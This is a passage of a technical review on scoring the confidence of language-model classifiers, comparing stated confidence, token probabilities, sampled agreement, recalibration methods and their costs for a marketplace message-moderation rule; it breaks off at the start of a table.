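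The majority answer to each question is the most common one among the replies, with ties broken at random. The verbalized score is the average confidence stated in the replies that gave this answer. Sampled agreement is the share of all replies that gave it, and the combined score is the unweighted average of the two. The table shows the mean AUROC for telling right majority answers from wrong ones.

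| Score | Traces | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalized | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Verbalized | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Verbalized confidence outperformed agreement in all three areas when both used the same number of traces. The combined score with two traces did better than either signal alone with eight, and adding six more traces to the combined score improved it by only about 0.02 outside mathematics.

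The results differed on some individual tasks. Agreement was better than verbalized confidence on law and on AIME, a mathematics competition, at every number of traces. With eight traces, it was also slightly better on physics and engineering. Combining the two signals with two traces did not beat the better signal alone with eight traces on AIME, law or GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions. The AIME results are uncertain because AIME had only 60 problems.

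The combined score works well with two traces because agreement alone can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves most cases tied, and the verbalized score alone ignores one of the replies when the two disagree. If the stated confidences are all above 50%, the combined score ranks every disagreement below every agreement and orders the cases within each group by confidence. The exact weights made little difference, as long as both signals counted.

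Del and colleagues also tried more elaborate methods, such as asking the model to verify its reasoning first or using a second call to grade the trace. None was consistently better than asking the model for its confidence.

These results may not carry over fully to yes/no classifiers. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice, and agreement reveals fewer errors when there are only two labels. The study also measured accuracy, not how well a score ranks positives above negatives.

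Combining the verbalized score with the sampled frequency may also help less when the score is a class probability. Suppose two traces end in "yes, 80" and "no, 60". The verbalized score in the study would be 0.80 or 0.60, depending on which answer was picked at random. If the marketplace instead converts each reply to a probability of "yes", it gets 0.80 and 0.40, and their average of 0.60 already reflects the disagreement. Averaging in the sampled frequency of 0.5 only changes the score to 0.55.

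### When to reason first

Whether to have the model reason first depends mainly on how much reasoning improves the labels, which an operator can measure on a sample of labelled cases. If direct answers are nearly as accurate and log-probabilities are available, it is better to score without reasoning, especially when avoiding false alarms is important. This also avoids paying for long reasoning traces. The marketplace's rule about payments is probably such a case, because most messages are short and a reader can judge them immediately.

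Reasoning is worth using when direct answers are often wrong, for example because the model has to do a calculation or check several conditions. The operator should then ask for a confidence after the trace instead of setting a threshold on the label's token probability. If the budget allows a second trace, averaging the converted confidences also takes disagreement between the traces into account.

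The marketplace could combine the approaches by scoring every message directly and having the model reason about only some of them. The undecided messages between its two thresholds are obvious candidates. It should also consider the messages it is about to block, since reasoning corrected nearly two thirds of Llama's false alarms. The run with reasoning only needs to return a label, because its token score would be close to 0 or 1. This matters with OpenAI's newer models, which provide log-probabilities only when reasoning is off. Averaging the direct score with 1 for a reasoned "yes" or 0 for a reasoned "no" should give almost the same ranking as averaging two token scores.

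## The methods compared on the same data, with their costs

Most of the results so far compare two methods at a time, on different models and tasks. Three studies ran several methods on the same cases, which makes comparison easier. Their findings still differ on which method is best, partly because the researchers drew their curves differently and tested the scores for different purposes.

### Yes/no questions with nine models

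Sun and colleagues used 1,000 items from MNLI, 1,000 from BoolQ (yes/no questions based on real queries) and 890 from PubMedQA. Between 62% and 66% of the items were positive. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0 and computed every score on the same 30% of each dataset. On BoolQ they dropped two models whose replies were often malformed, which left 25 combinations of model and dataset.

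A single stated confidence ranked the positives well once converted to a class probability, but it typically had only six levels of q, with 58% of cases on one of them. In an extreme example, GPT-4o-mini on MNLI had a precision-recall area of 0.963 but only two levels, so an operator could let it handle either every case or only those at the upper level. Token probabilities also took a single call and had more levels and slightly larger areas, but the researchers could get them for only two of the nine models.

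More calls did not always improve the results. Sun and colleagues also wrote ten versions of each prompt, converted each stated confidence to a class probability and averaged the ten. The table compares that average with a single stated confidence, using the mean area across models.

| Dataset | One stated confidence | Plain average over ten wordings |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.930 | 0.895 |
| MNLI | 0.917 | 0.587 |
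| PubMedQA | 0.910 | 0.847 |

On MNLI, the average did worse than a random ranking, which would score about 0.66. Sun and colleagues attribute this to conflicting polarity, meaning that a high number indicated "positive" under some wordings and "negative" under others. The marketplace would make the same mistake if it averaged the answers to "Does this message break the rule?" and "Is this message allowed?" without reversing the second. A clear violation might score 0.95 on the first and 0.05 on the second, which average to 0.50. Either fitting weights to labelled cases or checking each prompt by hand can correct the direction.

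The smaller losses on the other two datasets may be partly artificial, because straight-line interpolation favours the single stated confidence, which has more ties.

### How sampling fell from first place to last

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested five methods on four classification tasks, only one of which had two classes. The tasks were sorting sentences from film reviews into two or five levels of sentiment, assigning questions to ten topics, and judging how well a product matched a search. The test sets had 872 to 8,604 items. For the two sampling methods, they collected four answers per item at a temperature of 1, because earlier work had found that collecting more answers brought little improvement.

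The table gives the averages for Qwen3-32B without reasoning. AUROC measures how well the score separates right labels from wrong ones. The two areas are both under the accuracy-rejection curve, one with the points joined by straight lines and the other with steps. Cost is the total number of tokens, relative to asking for the label alone.

| Method | Share of cases on the five most common values | AUROC | ECE | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | Cost |
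|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled frequency | 100% | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.808 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
| Stated, one guess | 92% | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.758 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Stated, two guesses | 93% | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 2.3 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 45% | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.741 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Token probability | 0% | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 1.0 |

Sampled frequency ranks first when straight lines join the points on the curve and last when steps do. The cause is probably the right-hand end of the curve, where the operator rejects every answer and accuracy is 1 by convention. Suppose all four answers agree in 80% of cases, and 70% of those unanimous answers are right. No threshold can divide the unanimous cases, so once the operator has rejected everything else, the next point is the one at the right-hand end. A straight line between the two points has an average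 height of 0.85, while a step stays at 0.70. This stretch covers 80% of the curve's width, so the areas differ by 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, close to the measured fall of 0.125.

Nobody can achieve the accuracies along that line, even by rejecting unanimous cases at random. Sampled frequency also has the lowest AUROC of the five methods, even though AUROC gives half credit for ties. It therefore ranked first only because of the straight lines.

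Token probabilities have a larger area with steps than a single stated confidence (0.723 compared with 0.713) but a lower AUROC (0.623 compared with 0.661), probably because the area with steps penalizes ties in stated confidence more heavily. The area with steps matters more to an operator who needs precise thresholds.

Results were similar for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though its log-probabilities were not available, which left four methods. Sampled frequency ranked first of the four when the area was calculated under straight lines (0.814) but last when it was calculated under steps (0.703). Averaging four stated confidences gave the largest stepped area, 0.790, compared with 0.771 for a single stated confidence. Asking for two guesses in one reply gave a stepped area of 0.775 and the best AUROC (0.710) and ECE (0.131), at about a third of the cost of averaging four confidences.

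When the researchers repeated the tests with reasoning switched on, the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's token probability fell to 0.529, close to chance. A single stated confidence stayed at 0.659, and the average of four reached 0.688. This fits the earlier finding that a label's token probability mostly reflects the conclusion the model has already written.

Among the methods that need only text, asking for two guesses was the best value in this study. Averaging four stated confidences gave a slightly larger stepped area for both models but cost nearly three times as much. For Qwen3-32B, digit-weighted scores matched the area from averaging with a single call, but they need log-probabilities.

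### Twenty labels or twenty probabilities

Four answers may be too few to test sampling fairly, and Beyazit and colleagues used twenty, with Claude 3 Sonnet at a temperature of 1. They pooled their 11 yes/no datasets and tested each method on about 21,000 cases. Recall granularity is the cell width defined earlier, and lower is better.

| Method | Calls | Distinct values | Recall granularity | Precision-recall area |
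|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated probability | 1 | 15 | 0.451 | 0.73 |
| Label, then confidence in a second call | 2 | 16 | 0.377 | 0.72 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 15 | 0.399 | 0.71 |
| Sampled frequency | 20 | 97 | 0.552 | 0.73 |
| Average of stated probabilities | 20 | 2,291 | 0.018 | 0.78 |

Asking the model for a label twenty times ranked the cases no better than asking once for a probability, and it left larger gaps in recall. Asking for a probability in each of the twenty calls raised the area under the curve by 0.05 and closed most of those gaps. The researchers warn that straight-line interpolation overestimates the area when scores are coarse, so the true gain over a single stated probability may be larger.

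The gain may still be smaller for a marketplace with one rule, because having scores that are comparable between tasks improves results only on pooled data. When Beyazit and colleagues evaluated the datasets separately, no method was consistently better than the others. On one set of film reviews, averaging twenty stated probabilities raised AUROC only from 0.981 to 0.989, although the number of distinct values rose from 11 to 238. The model was already accurate on this single task, so the extra calls mainly made the scores finer-grained.

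The 97 distinct values for sampled frequency are puzzling, because twenty yes/no answers allow only 21 frequencies. Beyazit and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Rounding errors could make the software treat equal fractions as different, for example if it computes one as 0.3 and another as 1 − 0.7, but this would at most roughly double the 21 values.

A more likely explanation is that some replies were unusable. If the software discards those and divides by the number left, a case with 19 usable replies can score 1/19 or 2/19, which are not multiples of 1/20. Denominators from 1 to 20 give 129 possible values, enough to account for the 97. Denominators from 15 to 20 give only 91, so if this is the whole explanation, some cases lost at least six of their twenty replies.

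These additional values would not help rank the messages. If 18 of 19 usable answers are "yes" for one message and 19 of 20 for another, the scores are 0.947 and 0.950. The second message ranks higher only because one reply to the first was malformed. An operator who samples should record the number of usable answers and replace unusable ones where possible.

### Ranking classes or finding wrong answers

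Studies that measure different things can get very different results on the same dataset. On BoolQ, most of the models Sun and colleagues tested had precision-recall areas above 0.92 using one stated confidence. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of only 0.646 for stated confidence on the same dataset. That study used a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. It also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, while Sun and colleagues measured how well the converted score separated "yes" cases from "no" cases.

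A correct label helps to rank the classes regardless of the confidence attached to it. Llama 3.2 3B answered 78% of the BoolQ questions correctly, so if it was equally accurate on both classes, it would have had an AUROC of 0.78 even if it had given every answer the same confidence.

This also explains why methods often look similar when researchers measure class ranking. The label mostly determines the ranking, and methods that share the same labels can differ only in how they order the cases within each label. For the marketplace's review queue, the small differences between methods are the relevant result. If the marketplace wants to block messages without review, the relevant measure is how well each method finds wrong answers, where the differences are larger.

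### Two labels or many possible answers

Hobelsberger and colleagues also tested the same model on reading comprehension (SQuAD), trivia (TriviaQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They mostly used about 300 to 500 questions per method, and twice as many for a single stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC for finding wrong answers. For answers longer than one token, the token score is the probability of the whole answer.

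| Task | One stated confidence | Five stated confidences, separate calls | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.646 | 0.636 | 0.673 |
| SQuAD | 0.573 | 0.746 | 0.836 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.736 | 0.838 |

Token probabilities were much better than a single stated confidence on the three open tasks, but only slightly better on the yes/no questions. Aggregating confidence from five calls helped greatly on two of the open tasks but not at all on BoolQ. The gains on mathematics are therefore much larger than an operator should expect from changing methods on a yes/no classifier.

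The study also tested a score that multiplies the uncertainty from token probabilities by the disagreement among ten sampled answers. On BoolQ, this raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.673 to 0.687, and required generating ten more answers. On the mathematics problems, it lowered AUROC from 0.838 to 0.786.

Classification with many labels creates a different problem for token probabilities, because some labels have more tokens than others. Merdjanovska and colleagues average the log-probabilities of a label's tokens, which can give longer labels higher scores. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to the first token of "very positive" and then 100% to the second. The label scores √(0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.77, while a single-token label with a 60% probability scores 0.60, even though the model gave both labels the same overall probability. This may be one reason token probabilities had a lower AUROC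 than stated confidence in their study. The problem doesn't affect "yes" and "no" if each is a single token.

An operator can also turn a task with many labels into several true/false questions. Pauk and Pacheco (2025) did this in *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, where a model identified which of five moral themes each tweet by a member of the US Congress expressed. Choosing labels by the probability of "true" gave an F1 of 0.498, compared with 0.416 for stated confidence and 0.389 for sampling. When the model instead identified the moral role of a person or thing mentioned in the tweet, the probability of "true" was again best at 0.444, but sampling (0.387) did better than stated confidence (0.261).

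These F1 values measure the quality of the labels, not how well the scores rank cases. The stated-confidence prompt also contained no worked examples, while the other two contained five. The results support asking a separate true/false question about each label, but they don't isolate the effect of the scoring method.

### Stronger and weaker models

A model needs some skill to state a useful confidence. In the mathematics test by Hobelsberger and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but its accuracy was 65.1%. Tests on small models therefore tend to favour token probabilities, which a model produces even if it cannot describe its own uncertainty.

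This may partly explain the results in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), which tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on four-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated and the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among ten sampled answers came second overall, and stated numbers had the worst calibration. Some models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions such as "state your confidence". Instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence but worsened that of token probabilities and sampling. The ranking of methods could therefore differ for tuned commercial models.

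A small test in *How Confident are AI Classifiers About Their Own Confidence?* (Circo, 2026) found the opposite order. GPT-5-nano read 500 short hospital records and chose the injured body part from 26 codes, and 86% of its choices were right. It stated a confidence above 0.9 for 239 records and coded about 98% of those correctly. Its token probability was above 0.9 for 434 records and averaged 0.99 for them, but only 92% of those codes were right. ECE, calculated from the published bins, is about 0.04 for the stated confidence and 0.09 for the token probability.

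Circo obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5-nano even though OpenAI's documentation rules this out, so others may not be able to repeat the test. But Beyazit and colleagues found a similar pattern in their open Qwen model. Its stated probabilities had lower calibration error than its token probabilities at both ends of the scale, though the token probabilities had a smoother calibration curve.

How much extra calls help also depends on the strength of the model. In the data from Sun and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was 66% accurate on MNLI, and combining ten wordings with fitted weights raised its precision-recall area from 0.799 to 0.952. Across the eight combinations with more than 90% accuracy, the same method changed the area by an average of only 0.004. An operator should therefore try a better model or prompt before paying for ten calls to a weak model.

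### The wording of the request

GPT-5-nano's results also depended heavily on the setup. It had a single level of q on all three datasets in Sun and colleagues' study, but its stated confidence ranged from about 0.2 to nearly 1 in Circo's test. The tasks and prompts differed. Circo provided the official coding rules and labelled examples, and asked for a reason of at most ten words before the confidence. So a constant score in one experiment is weak evidence that the model can't produce varied scores.

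Xia, Ulmer and colleagues measured this sensitivity in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), using nine models and four sets of open questions. To test stated confidence, they kept the answer fixed and asked for a confidence score in seven different ways. In one example, GPT-4o's confidence in the same answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. P(True), the token probability that the answer is true, had the best AUROC of the five methods tested, but it was also sensitive to wording and ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 in the same example.

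Stated confidence varied most on average across prompt versions, but part of the difference may come from larger changes to its prompts. Its seven prompts used different numerical scales and also asked for phrases such as "almost certain". For the methods based on token probabilities, the researchers changed only the instruction to answer, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question".

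Results for both methods can vary enough to reverse a comparison between two studies. The marketplace can avoid this problem by testing its own prompt and model on a few hundred labelled messages. It can collect several scores in the same test, because one call can return a label with its log-probabilities and then a stated confidence, and repeating the call provides the samples.

### What ten answers cost

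Merdjanovska and colleagues count tokens rather than money, treat input and output tokens alike, and assume that the operator pays for the input again with every sample. The actual bill depends on how long the prompt is, how much more an output token costs than an input token, and whether the provider charges for a repeated prompt.

Write n for the number of input tokens, m for the number of output tokens per answer, and r for the price of an output token relative to an input token. If the operator pays for the input with every answer, K answers cost K times as much as one. If the operator pays for the input only once,

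cost relative to one answer = (n + K × r × m) / (n + r × m).

Suppose the marketplace's prompt has 2,000 tokens, mostly the text of the rule, and the answer has 5. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. One answer then costs as much as 2,000 + 5 × 5 = 2,025 input tokens. Ten answers cost as much as 20,250 input tokens if the marketplace pays for the prompt each time. If it pays for the prompt once, they cost as much as 2,000 + 10 × 25 = 2,250 input tokens, about 1.1 times the cost of one answer.

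Reasoning removes most of this saving. If the model writes 1,000 reasoning tokens before each answer, and the provider charges for them as output, one answer costs 2,000 + 5 × 1,005 = 7,025. Ten answers cost 2,000 + 50,250 = 52,250 with the input paid for once. That is 7.4 times as much as one answer, because almost all of the cost is for output, which the model generates anew each time.

The next table converts these figures into a daily bill for 10,000 messages, at an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens. The middle column shows the bill if the provider charges a tenth of that price for input it has recently processed.

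| | One answer | Ten, input paid each time | Ten, repeated input at a tenth | Ten, input paid once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | $20.25 | $202.50 | $40.50 | $22.50 |
| 1,000 reasoning tokens | $70.25 | $702.50 | $540.50 | $522.50 |

To pay for the input only once, the marketplace usually needs an interface that returns several independent outputs for a single prompt. The other way to save is prompt caching, a discount on repeated input. Both depend on the provider's current terms for the model, so the marketplace should check these before budgeting for sampling. The terms may set a minimum prompt length or add a fee for storing the prompt. Calls sent at the same moment may also miss the discount because the provider has not finished processing the first one.

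Caching makes single answers cheaper too, since the rule is the same for every message. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 input tokens are the rule, which is always in the cache, and 100 are the message. The first answer for a message costs 190 + 100 + 25 = 315. Each later answer costs 190 + 10 + 25 = 225, because the message is now cached too. Ten answers cost 2,340, or 7.4 times as much as one. The daily bill for ten answers per message is $23.40, little more than the $20.25 for one answer without caching. The marketplace should compare total bills, because the multiple can rise just from the single answer getting cheaper.

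The relative cost of asking for a confidence also depends on the length of the prompt. The request raised the number of tokens by 70% for Merdjanovska and colleagues, presumably because many of their texts were single sentences or short product searches. If it adds 40 input tokens and 10 output tokens to the marketplace's prompt, one answer costs 2,040 + 5 × 15 = 2,115, an increase of 4%. If the provider charges for the prompt only once, ten such answers cost 2,790, or 1.4 times as much as a single label, so averaging stated confidences is affordable for a direct classifier.

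If the provider does charge, the results above give little reason to pay for ten bare labels. Some researchers instead obtain several answers from a single call. Hobelsberger and colleagues compared this with five separate calls and found similar AUROCs for stated confidence on BoolQ, 0.646 for one call and 0.636 for five. The operator still has to make sure that the single call returns independent answers rather than a list the model writes in one reply.

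Sampling two reasoning traces per message costs much less than sampling ten, and 1.7 times as much as sampling one if the input is paid for only once. Having the model reason about only some of the messages costs even less. If the marketplace scores all 10,000 messages directly and runs a single reasoning trace on the 1,000 least certain, it pays about $27 a day, compared with $70 for reasoning about every message.

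### The methods side by side

The last column gives the cost relative to one label, using the marketplace's prompt with no reasoning and no caching across messages. Where there are two figures, the lower applies if the marketplace pays for the input once, and the higher if it pays for it again with each answer.

| Method | Access | Ranking | Levels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | Text | Good for classes if the labels are accurate, weaker for finding wrong answers | Usually 2 to 13 levels of q | 1.04 |
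| Two guesses with probabilities | Text | Slightly better than one guess at finding wrong answers | About as few as for one guess | Slightly above 1.04 |
| Label-token probability, no reasoning | Log-probabilities | Slightly better than stated confidence for classes, mixed results for finding wrong answers | Nearly one per case, but most are close to 1 | 1.0 |
| Digit-weighted score | Log-probabilities | Slightly better than the printed number | Hundreds to thousands | 1.04 |
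| Ten sampled labels | Text | Better than stated confidence in small open models, otherwise level or worse | 11 frequencies and 6 levels of q, with most cases at the top | 1.1 to 10 |
| Average of ten stated confidences | Text | Among the best text-only methods, with small gains on a single task | Up to 201 values if the model states multiples of 5% | 1.4 to 10.4 |

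## Turning raw scores into probabilities and adding thresholds

None of the scores compared so far is a dependable probability without adjustment. With a few hundred labelled messages, the marketplace can fit a function that converts each score into the expected share of violations among messages with that score. The function can't separate messages that have the same score. To separate them, the marketplace has to add random noise, combine several answers or compare the messages with each other.

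### Temperature, Platt and isotonic recalibration

The first two methods work on the logit of the raw score s. Write σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns a logit back into a probability. The corrected score is then

temperature scaling: σ(logit(s) / T),
Platt scaling: σ(a × logit(s) + b).

Platt scaling is a logistic regression with the logit as its only input. Software usually chooses its constants to make the observed labels most probable. Isotonic regression, which has no formula, starts from the observed share of violations at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower share than the score below it, the method merges the two levels and gives both their combined share.

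Suppose the marketplace has 200 labelled messages at five score levels. The last three columns show the scores after each correction.

| Raw score | Messages | Violations | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 4 (4%) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.15 | 20 | 5 (25%) | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 8 (40%) | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.375 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 7 (35%) | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.375 |
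| 0.95 | 40 | 30 (75%) | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The best temperature, about 1.8, pulls all scores towards 0.5. This improves the top score but makes the bottom one, which was nearly right, less accurate. Most messages scored 0.80 or 0.90 are innocent, but no temperature can move those scores below 0.5. Platt scaling can, because b shifts every logit in the same direction (here a is 0.595 and b is −1.08). It has only two constants, though, so it can't fit the data exactly at every score. Isotonic regression fits the data closely, but here it merges two levels into one.

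*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) measured how many distinct confidence levels remain after calibration. Eleven open models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence, which gave 22 combinations of model and question set. Platt scaling kept every level in all 22. Isotonic regression reduced the number of levels from 20.2 to 5.3 on average, and in some cases to one.

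Shen also proves a limit on temperature scaling. If a model always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time, its corrected confidence stays above 50% at any temperature, so ECE must exceed 0.5 minus the accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B was 22.4% accurate on one question set, so the limit was 0.276, and the best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060. A yes/no classifier is rarely wrong more than half the time, so this limit seldom affects its confidence in its answer. The limit can still affect its class probability if most of the messages it flags are innocent, as at 0.80 and 0.90 in the table.

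With more than two labels, temperature scaling also depends on the probabilities of the labels the model did not choose. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) points out that it can therefore change the confidence of two cases with the same top probability by different amounts. In one group of cases in that paper, the median confidence was 0.999, which Platt scaling with the group's constants, a = 0.25 and b = −0.45, lowers to 0.78.

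### How many labels it takes

The scikit-learn documentation advises against using isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 labelled cases, because it tends to overfit. For example, if only three messages get the highest score and all three are violations, isotonic regression assigns that score a probability of 1.

Experiments with smaller samples had more favourable results. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the answer probabilities of open models on mathematics questions, and 50 labelled answers were enough to reduce ECE substantially. In Shen's tests, which used 200 labels per question set, isotonic regression and Platt scaling had similar calibration errors. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) used larger samples and also found little difference between the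 two, but found temperature scaling generally ineffective. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports larger differences between methods for Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence on one set of factual questions. ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.302 with temperature scaling, 0.075 with isotonic regression and 0.008 with Platt scaling. With a few hundred labels, Platt scaling therefore looks like the best default, mainly because it also keeps every threshold available.

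The number of mistakes in the sample matters as well as the sample's size. Ma and colleagues found that recalibration needed fewer labels on a harder question set, which they attributed to its greater number of confident errors. A small random sample of easy questions may contain almost none, and so give little information about how overconfident the model is.

A fitted correction often fails on another task or model. Ma and colleagues fitted an isotonic correction to Llama's answers on easy mathematics problems, and it lowered ECE on hard ones by 0.209. But a correction fitted on the hard problems raised ECE on the easy ones by 0.189, and one fitted to Qwen's answers raised Llama's ECE on the easy problems by 0.458. Thresholds also transfer poorly. Shen chose thresholds on science questions to keep errors below 20%, then reused them on questions about common misconceptions. All five models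 tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The marketplace should therefore repeat the fit whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the rule.

Proving that a threshold is safe takes more labels than fitting a curve. If a threshold fixed in advance accepts n answers and none are wrong, the true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, so a 5% limit requires 59 accepted answers without a mistake. If the operator instead picks the best of several thresholds, Shen divides the permitted 5% chance of being wrong by the number of candidates, which raises the requirement to 117 answers for 20 candidates. A score with more levels therefore needs more labels, unless the operator narrows down the candidates beforehand. With 200 labels, the procedure approved a threshold for a 20% error limit in only 3 of the 22 combinations, and for a 10% limit in none.

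### Correcting for a changed share of violations

In the sample of 200 messages, 27% are violations. Suppose the marketplace built the sample from 54 known violations and 146 known innocent messages, but only 5% of its daily messages break the rule. The isotonic score of 0.75 would then be far too high for daily messages.

Write π for the share of violations in the sample and π′ for the share in daily traffic. The correction multiplies the odds, s / (1 − s), by a constant:

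new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

A score of 0.75 has odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3. The constant is (0.05/0.95) / (0.27/0.73) = 0.142. Multiplying the two gives new odds of 0.427, so the corrected score is 0.427/1.427 = 0.30.

Counting messages gives the same answer. Of 10,000 daily messages, 500 are violations, and 30/54 of these (278) have a raw score of 0.95. Of the 9,500 innocent messages, 10/146 (651) also have that score. Violations therefore make up 278 of the 929 messages with that score, or 30%.

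*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives the version for any number of labels. The formula multiplies each label's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The paper wrongly states that the formula assumes the probability of a label given the case stays the same, which is the quantity the formula changes. The mix of cases within each label has to stay the same, as *Shift Happens* (2021) correctly states. This condition fails if sellers change how they write their requests, because the violations are then different.

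Whether the correction helps also depends on how the marketplace collects its sample. If staff label extra messages because they have high scores, the sample contains more violations than daily traffic, but the share of violations at each score is still right, so the correction would make the probabilities worse. The correction is appropriate when staff select messages by their true label, or when violations become more or less common without changing in character.

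On the logit scale, the correction adds ln 0.142 = −1.95 to every score. This is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −1.95, which temperature scaling can't reproduce. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the correction doesn't change the size of an error on the logit scale, but it can increase or decrease the error in probability. For example, if the score of 0.75 should have been 0.80, the corrected score should be 0.36 instead of 0.30.

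### A gain that came from the grid of thresholds

Sun and colleagues applied temperature scaling to label-token scores, with temperatures between 1.9 and 6.8. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of cases the system could handle alone with at most 5% errors rose from 0–5% to 63–75%, depending on the dataset. This is surprising because temperature scaling preserves the order of q.

This happened because they tried only 200 evenly spaced thresholds, about 0.005 apart. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have q = 0.9999 and include 2 errors, 30 have q = 0.996 and include 6 errors, and the rest score much lower. The two highest thresholds on the grid are 0.995 and 1. A threshold of 0.995 accepts 90 answers with 8 errors, which is too many for a 5% limit, and a threshold of 1 accepts none. Coverage at 5% is therefore zero, even though a threshold of 0.999 would accept 60 answers with 2 errors and meet the limit.

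At a temperature of 4, the two confidences become 0.909 and 0.799, so a threshold of 0.85 accepts the first 60 answers, with an error rate of 3.3%. A threshold of 0.999 on the raw scores would accept the same 60. Sun and colleagues point out that an operator who stores exact thresholds gains no coverage from temperature scaling, only better probabilities and scores that are easier to read.

When software accepts thresholds with only two decimals, temperature scaling is a practical remedy. Otherwise, the marketplace can choose its thresholds from the scores that occur in its own data. The coverage figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the best threshold on the same cases they used to measure coverage.

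### Adding noise to split ties

Beyazit and colleagues developed two ways to create more thresholds by adding random numbers to a stated probability. The first needs no labels. It increases each probability by a random amount smaller than the gap to the next higher value the model has used. If the model uses 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95, a message at 0.85 gets a random score between 0.85 and 0.95, so it still ranks above every message at 0.80 and below every message at 0.95. In the published code, scores of exactly 1 receive no noise, so messages tied at 1 stay tied.

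The second method trains a small neural network, f, on labelled cases. The new score is

σ(f(stated probabilities) + z / w),

where z is a random number from a standard normal distribution and w is a positive constant learned together with the network. Training rewards accurate scores but also penalizes a large w, which keeps some noise in the result. The network has only two hidden layers of eight units and never reads the message. It sees the stated probability of each class, or two sets of these in a version that calls the model twice.

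The table shows results for Claude 3 Sonnet on the 11 pooled datasets. Lower recall granularity is better.

| Method | Calls | Distinct values | Recall granularity | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated probability | 1 | 15 | 0.451 | 0.73 |
| Noise within the gaps | 1 | 18,673 | 0.037 | 0.72 |
| Trained network | 1 | 20,596 | 0.001 | 0.74 |
| Trained network | 2 | 20,607 | 0.001 | 0.79 |

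The two-call network matched the average of twenty stated probabilities, which had an area of 0.78, though the network's result has an error margin of 0.05. When Beyazit and colleagues trained the network without noise, the ranking improved but the number of distinct values did not, so the extra values come from the noise. As with averaging, the ranking improved mainly on the pooled data. On separate datasets, the network did about as well as adding noise that needs no labels.

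Sun and colleagues' results seem to contradict the claim that noise is useful. When they added small random amounts to stated confidences, the number of cases the system could handle within a fixed error limit did not change in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset they tested.

The two studies measure different things. Noise creates new operating points because it lets an operator select part of a tied group. But the selection is random, so on average the selected cases are wrong as often as the rest of the group. In the earlier example with a 10% error limit, random tie-breaking raised the number of accepted answers from 60 to 75, because the first 60 had fewer errors than the limit allowed. The 15 extra answers still had an expected error rate of 30%. A score that ranked the 28 right answers in the remaining 40 above the wrong ones would have let the operator accept 94.

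Noise can therefore increase coverage only if the better levels leave some of the error limit unused. The threshold grid in the experiment by Sun and colleagues may also have missed such gains, because few thresholds could have split a tie if the noise was much smaller than the 0.005 gap between thresholds.

Adding noise is an easy way for the marketplace to meet a quota, such as exactly 200 messages for review, or to set recall more precisely, but it doesn't help identify which tied messages are more likely to be violations. To keep decisions repeatable, the marketplace should draw the random number once per message and store it.

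### Weighting ten answers with labelled cases

More informative thresholds require more information about each case. Sun and colleagues obtained it either from the ten wordings described earlier or from ten narrower yes/no questions written for each dataset, such as whether two sentences share many words. Each reply gives a number x between 0 and 1, and a logistic regression fitted to labelled cases combines them:

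s = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b).

With the narrower questions followed by temperature scaling, the median number of distinct values of q rose from 6 to 228 in test sets of about 300 cases. The share of cases with the most common value fell from 58% to 3%.

The effect on ranking varied widely. The table gives the precision-recall area for five of the 25 combinations.

| Model and dataset | One stated confidence | Ten narrower questions | Ten wordings |
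|---|---|---|---|
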